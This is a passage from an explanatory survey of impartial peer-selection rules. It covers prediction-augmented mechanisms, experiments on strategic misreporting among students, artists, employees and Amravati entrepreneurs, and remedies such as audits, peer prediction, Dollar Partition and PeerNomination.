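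If the prediction is correct, each of the leader's supporters comes before the leader with probability ρ, so the consistency is ρ. If it is wrong, the predicted member may be one of the real leader's supporters. In that case, the predicted member comes before the leader with probability 1 − ρ, and each other supporter with probability 1/2. The robustness is therefore 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.8, the winner gets on average at least 80% of the leader's votes if the prediction is correct and at least 20% if it is wrong.

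No impartial rule offers a better trade-off when members may make any number of nominations, because consistency and robustness cannot add up to more than 1. A lottery between the predicted member and the ordinary permutation mechanism can give the same guarantees. But if everyone else nominates the same single member and the prediction names somebody else, the lottery may well miss that member. The new rule misses that member only if they come first or second in the order, which is unlikely in a large group.

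Predictions are more useful when each member casts exactly one nomination or when there are two prizes:

| Setting | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One winner, any number of nominations | ρ | 1 − ρ |
| One winner, one nomination each | 1 | 1/2 |
| Up to two winners, any number of nominations | 1 | 1/2 |
| Up to three winners, ρ = 1/2 | 5/6 | 19/36, or about 0.53 |
| Up to three winners, ρ = 1 | 1 | 19/54, or about 0.35 |

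When each member makes one nomination, the rule puts the predicted member last, so all of that member's supporters come earlier in the order. With two winners, it puts the two predicted members at opposite ends of the order and runs the permutation mechanism in both directions. The two-winner rule does not use chance, and its robustness equals the best guarantee that a rule without chance or a prediction can achieve, so using the prediction does not weaken the guarantee.

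For three or more winners, the rule randomly divides the group into one part per winner, with one predicted member in each part. It then chooses a winner from each part, using ρ to place the predicted member in the order. As the number of winners grows, the consistency approaches 1 and the robustness approaches about 0.63. The prediction is less useful when there are very many winners, because Alon and colleagues' random partition approaches a ratio of 1 without a prediction.

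A slightly wrong prediction is still useful. If the predicted member has 90% of the leader's votes, a rule with a consistency of 1 guarantees at least 90%. But the prediction must not depend on the members' ballots. If the organisers based it on early ballots, members could use their votes to influence it and change their own chances of being chosen, so the rule would no longer be impartial.

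## Do people manipulate when they judge their competitors, and do the remedies work?

The case for impartial rules depends on two assumptions: people will misreport if it helps them win, and they will report honestly if it does not. Experiments strongly support the first but only partly support the second.

### Counting a rival's envelopes

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid 160 students, in sessions of eight, to spend half an hour printing letters, putting them in envelopes and addressing the envelopes by hand. The students in each session then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of a sample on a scale from 0 to 1, and a supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to assess everything as a neutral benchmark.

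Students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and some sessions added a $25 bonus for the most productive student. Each student's output was measured either by the supervisor's assessment alone or by the average of the supervisor's and the seven peers' assessments.

| Payment | Envelopes made | Letter carrier's count, adjusted for quality | Peers' count, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
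| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, peers help decide | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When peers helped decide who won the bonus, they credited one another with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. Students in these sessions also made about 2.5 fewer envelopes than when the supervisor decided alone. Only 60% of them said afterwards that they had expected a correct count, compared with 89% of all participants. They also made fewer envelopes than students in the sessions without a bonus, but this difference disappears once the analysis controls for these expectations. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people work less when they expect their rivals to cheat them. But the students were asked about their expectations after judging one another, and those who had just cheated may have been more likely to suspect others.

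Most of the cheating was moderate. Students could maximise their chance of the bonus by reporting zero for everybody else, but only 9 of about 280 counts were zero. Students mainly undercounted the work of those who had produced more than they had. They marked down quality more freely than quantity, since a low opinion of someone's handwriting is hard to disprove.

The experiment also shows how people behave when their reports cannot affect their own pay, as under an impartial rule. Without a bonus, students had nothing to gain from marking others down, even when peers' assessments counted, and their assessments were close to the letter carrier's. When there was a bonus but only the supervisor's opinion counted, students still took almost one envelope off their rivals' totals, though this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.09). If it is real, competition makes people harsher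 even when they gain nothing from it, and an impartial rule will not remove all of the bias.

The published article, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), covers 224 students, according to Olckers and Walsh. Its main conclusion is still that competition increases effort only when rivals cannot undermine one another.

### Artists and colleagues

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied judgements of creative work, which leave more room for opinion. Its 144 participants produced art and graded work by three peers. Olckers and Walsh report that participants gave direct competitors lower scores than other peers when the winners had to share a prize. When every winner received the same prize and the number of winners was unlimited, participants scored both groups about equally.

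This fits the theory well, since one competitor's success does not reduce another's chances if anyone who is good enough can win. Competition made the art more diverse, but it also made reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. Times Higher Education reported that more works were rejected without any improvement in the quality of those accepted.

Similar behaviour occurs at work. Olckers and Walsh describe a 2019 field study by Huang and three co-authors in which 432 employees graded one another. Employees gave lower grades to coworkers eligible for the same promotion and tended to inflate the grades of those who were not. An impartial rule addresses only the first distortion, because the second does not come from a wish to win.

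Restrictions on who may win can also change whom people treat as rivals. In an experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues with 200 students, groups of two men and two women competed for two higher payments and reported how many tasks the others had completed. When at least one of the payments had to go to a woman, participants were more likely to under-report women's work. This happened because women now targeted the other woman in their group, while men treated both sexes alike.

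### Business grants in Amravati

A field experiment in India measured what peers know about one another and how much of it they hide. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) recruited 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati and put them in groups of about five neighbours. The owners ranked themselves and one another on income, assets, expected profits, and how much a $100 grant would increase each one's profits. The researchers then gave grants to a third of the owners by lottery and tracked profits.

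The neighbours were well informed. In the published version, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) estimate that a grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value on average, and by 24% to 30% for people whose neighbours had placed them in the top third. Each additional neighbour's report, up to the four available, improved the prediction. Adding people's self-rankings did not improve it significantly, which suggests that an impartial rule may lose little by ignoring self-assessments.

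To see what happens when reports have consequences, the researchers told half of the groups that whoever their peers ranked highest on certain questions would get extra lottery tickets. In those groups, the correlation between reports and actual outcomes was 30% to 34% lower. Entrepreneurs favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends.

Neighbours always ranked growth prospects before anyone mentioned these extra tickets. The high returns for the top third therefore show what neighbours know, but an agency that announced in advance that rankings would decide its grants would probably do worse.

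Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data and found one minor coding error that did not change the overall conclusions.

### Many people manipulate badly

People who want to manipulate a ranking may not know how. Olckers and Walsh describe an experiment in which Stelmakh and colleagues encouraged 55 students to improve their position by misreporting their rankings of four peers. Many reversed their honest ranking, although the best strategy is to put the closest rivals at the bottom and the most distant ones at the top.

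Reversing the ranking can backfire for someone near the bottom, because their closest rivals are the other weak candidates, and reversal moves those candidates up. The difficulty of finding the best lie gives a group some protection, but not for long. With some prompting, most students found the best strategy after a few practice rounds against honest computer players. The best strategy is harder to find against people who may also be manipulating, because it then depends on their lies.

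### Mistakes, favouritism and collusion

Even honest members make mistakes. In a study by Dupas and colleagues, which Olckers and Walsh discuss, residents of Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, ranked their neighbours from poorest to richest. The rankings contained many cycles and matched other measures of wealth only weakly. Members who agree can also be wrong. In a study by Trachtman and colleagues, residents agreed about who was in need, but their rankings reflected long-term circumstances and missed people who needed help immediately.

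Such mistakes are a problem for procedures, like those of Amorós, that assume everyone knows who deserves the prize. In Amravati, people had visited each fellow group member an average of 22 times in the previous month, yet groups agreed completely on someone's growth prospects in fewer than 15% of cases.

Favouritism is a deeper problem, because an impartial rule still lets members help their friends and relatives. Suppose a group gives a prize to everyone with at least two votes from others. If member 1's cousin has one vote, member 1 can win the cousin a prize by casting the second, without affecting whether member 1 gets one.

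Impartiality can even make favouritism less risky for the voter. Under plurality rule, voting for a popular cousin may make the voter lose the prize, so members who put winning first have a reason to hold back. An impartial rule removes that reason because a member's vote cannot affect whether that member wins.

If the organisers know who is related to whom, they can put relatives in the same group and have each group judge only members of other groups. Xu and colleagues handle conflicts of interest in conference reviewing this way. This becomes difficult in a small field, because if A has written papers with B, and B with C, all three must be in the same group, and a chain of such links may connect nearly everyone.

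Organisers who do not know about these ties can ask group members about them. In Amravati, the researchers asked members to name one another's closest peers and used the answers to detect favouritism. Members might answer less honestly if they knew that naming two people as friends would disqualify one from judging the other. Excluding friends may also leave too few judges, since two thirds of the entrepreneurs named a relative or close friend in their own small group.

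Even selfish members may trade votes under an impartial rule, sometimes in rings. In academic peer review, for example, A may praise B, B praise C, and C praise A. Dividing the members into groups that judge only outsiders prevents such deals within a group, but not between groups. Alon and colleagues proved that any rule that prevents such deals entirely can guarantee little better than a random choice of winners.

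A group can still avoid making collusion unnecessarily profitable. Suppose an aid agency supports anyone who claims to be poor if a neighbour agrees. A rich claimant can then offer the neighbour part of the money for agreeing. Rai (2002) proposes a fixed budget for each pair of neighbours. If both are said to be poor, each gets half, and if only one is, that person gets everything. A poor person who vouches for a rich neighbour therefore loses half of the budget. The rich neighbour gains only that half, so they can't compensate the poor person and still come out ahead. The drawback is that poor people with poor neighbours receive less than poor people with rich ones.

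These weaknesses don't necessarily make peer judgement worse than the alternatives, since a central office may cost more and have less information. In Malawi, village chiefs were more likely to give food subsidies to their own relatives, but Olckers and Walsh note that studies finding such favouritism conclude that local decisions can still be the best option.

### Checking reports

Audits give members a reason to be honest, even about people they like or dislike, if someone can establish the truth. Checking everyone would make the members' reports unnecessary, so organisers need to choose whom to check.

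In Rai's model, the agency investigates when neighbours contradict each other and punishes whoever lied. If everyone is perfectly informed, the threat may keep everyone honest, so that the agency never has to investigate. But if people make mistakes, a contradiction doesn't prove that anyone lied. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore test whether people's reports help their own position by more than chance would explain. Such a test could detect members who push down close rivals, but not those who only help a cousin, since that doesn't improve their own position.

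Teachers can also audit peer grading by grading a few assignments themselves and mixing them in with the others that students grade. Students don't know which ones the teacher has checked, so they have a reason to grade them all carefully. Chakraborty and colleagues developed this method and tested it with 69 students.

When members want to avoid being chosen, an audit can give them a direct incentive to nominate honestly. Bao and colleagues model a criminal network in which the authorities pick one member at random and ask them to name another. The authorities investigate both and fine only the one who has committed more crime, so the first member's best chance of escaping the fine is to name the worst offender they know. In an experiment with 300 students, allowing such nominations reduced the overall level of crime.

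### Paying for accuracy

Organisers who cannot check the truth may reward people for agreeing with one another. The US National Science Foundation tried this in a pilot scheme in which each applicant ranked seven other proposals. Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020) explain in *PEERNOMINATION* that applicants received a bonus for being close to the average of the other reviewers. They consider the results encouraging, but the scheme was not impartial, and it rewarded applicants for guessing what others would say, so an expert who recognised a brilliant but unfashionable proposal would do better by marking it down.

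*Peer prediction* avoids this by also asking what people expect others to say. Hussam and colleagues used a version called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes devised in 2012. Suppose the question is whether member 4 runs the best business in the group, and three people answer it:

1. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many of the others will say yes.
2. The organisers take the second person's prediction, say 50%. If the first person says yes, they raise it, perhaps to 60%. If the first person says no, they lower it to 40%.
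3. They pay the first person more if the adjusted prediction is closer to the third person's answer. They also pay for the accuracy of the first person's own prediction.

People who think that member 4 is best have a piece of evidence that the second person lacked. They should therefore expect more agreement than the second person predicted, so saying yes pays better. By the same reasoning, saying no pays better for those who disagree. This holds only if the others are honest too, so the method makes honesty an equilibrium but does not prevent collusion.

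In Amravati, the researchers did not explain the payment formula but told participants that honest people would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two thirds of a day's wage. The payments made reports about other people substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards relatives and close friends. They did little to improve people's reports about themselves, which an impartial rule would ignore anyway. Letting neighbours see one another's rankings did not improve accuracy when grants were at stake.

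A payment of 100 rupees may not be enough to prevent misreporting when misreporting can secure a whole grant. The researchers awarded only one extra ticket per question, and each person already had 20. In a group of five with one grant of 6,000 rupees, an extra ticket raised the holder's chance from 20% to 20.8%, which is worth about 48 rupees. The participants did not know how many tickets they were competing for, so they may have thought the stakes were higher.

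Payments and impartial rules can complement each other. Under an impartial rule, selfish members gain nothing by lying, so even a small payment gives them a reason to be accurate. Members who want to help a relative need a larger payment.

### Choosing several winners from a few reviews each

A funding agency with 120 applicants cannot ask each one to judge the other 119. Two impartial methods select many winners even though each member reviews only a few others.

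*Dollar Partition*, by Aziz and colleagues, divides the members into random groups, and each member reviews people only in other groups. A simple partition would choose the same number of winners from every group, which is unfair if most of the best candidates happen to be in one of them. Dollar Partition lets the reviews decide how many winners each group gets:

1. Each member divides one point among the people they review.
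2. Each group's share of the prizes equals its share of all the points.
3. The members with the best reviews in each group fill its places.

For example, suppose that 12 members in three groups of four compete for three prizes:

| Group | Points received | Share of the points | Places earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| **B** | 4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **C** | 2 | 1/6 | 0.5 |

The original method rounds fractions up, which here gives four winners instead of three. *Exact Dollar Partition* uses a lottery instead. Group B always gets one place, and the other two either both go to group A or are split between A and C, with equal probability.

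The method is impartial because members of A must give their whole point to people in B and C. They therefore cannot change A's total, and the chance that A's fraction is rounded up depends only on that total. They also cannot affect who wins within A, because only people outside A review its members.

*PeerNomination*, by Mattei and colleagues, needs no groups. If 30 of 120 members should win and everyone reviews nine others, a deserving member should usually be in the top quarter of a reviewer's list. A quarter of nine is 2.25, so the method works as follows:

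1. Each reviewer nominates the first two people on their list for certain, and the third with a probability of 1/4.
2. A member wins if at least five of their nine reviewers nominate them.

Like the quota rule for group identification, the method is impartial because it decides each case separately and members do not review themselves.

The drawback is that the number of winners varies, and even with accurate reviews the average can miss the target. With 130 members, 30 prizes and nine reviews each, the average is only slightly above 27, but letting each reviewer nominate an extra 0.13 of a person brings it close to 30. The organisers must fix this adjustment before reading the reviews. Otherwise, members could vote against others to reduce the number of winners. The organisers would then relax the standard, improving those members' own chances.

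If reviewers disagree, the number of winners can be far from the number of prizes. Suppose three members compete for one prize, and each is first on one list and second on another. Each then wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others, so there is a 1 in 27 chance that nobody wins and an 8 in 27 chance that all three do.

### What impartiality costs when reviewers are honest

Simulations show how rules perform in more typical cases than the worst cases that guarantees cover. Mattei and colleagues simulated 120 members, with 15 to 35 prizes and 5 to 11 reviews per member. Every simulated reviewer tried to report the true ranking but made random mistakes. They measured accuracy as the share of the truly best candidates who won.

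The benchmark was the Borda count, which gives candidates more points the higher a reviewer ranks them and selects those with the most points. It is not impartial, but it works very well when everyone is honest. The gap in performance between it and an impartial method therefore shows how much is lost by requiring impartiality.

When each member reviewed nine others, PeerNomination was nearly as accurate as the Borda count for every number of prizes tested, so impartiality reduced accuracy only slightly. It was more accurate than Exact Dollar Partition in most cases. PeerNomination usually chose slightly more winners than planned, but it was still more accurate overall when both methods had to choose the same number. Exact Dollar Partition did better when each member reviewed only five others, which left a PeerNomination reviewer little more than one nomination to give. Methods that divide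 members into groups lost about 3% to 4% in accuracy as the number of groups rose from two to ten, a loss PeerNomination avoids because it does not use groups.

Dividing members into groups can also prevent the best reviewer for a paper from judging it, because at a real conference that reviewer may be in the same group as the paper's author. These simulations leave out this drawback because they treat all reviewers as equally competent.

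The simulated reviewers also had no friends, enemies or secret agreements. The results therefore show that impartiality can be achieved with little loss of accuracy when people are honest. They don't show how accurate either method would be among the entrepreneurs of Amravati, who favoured their relatives as well as themselves.
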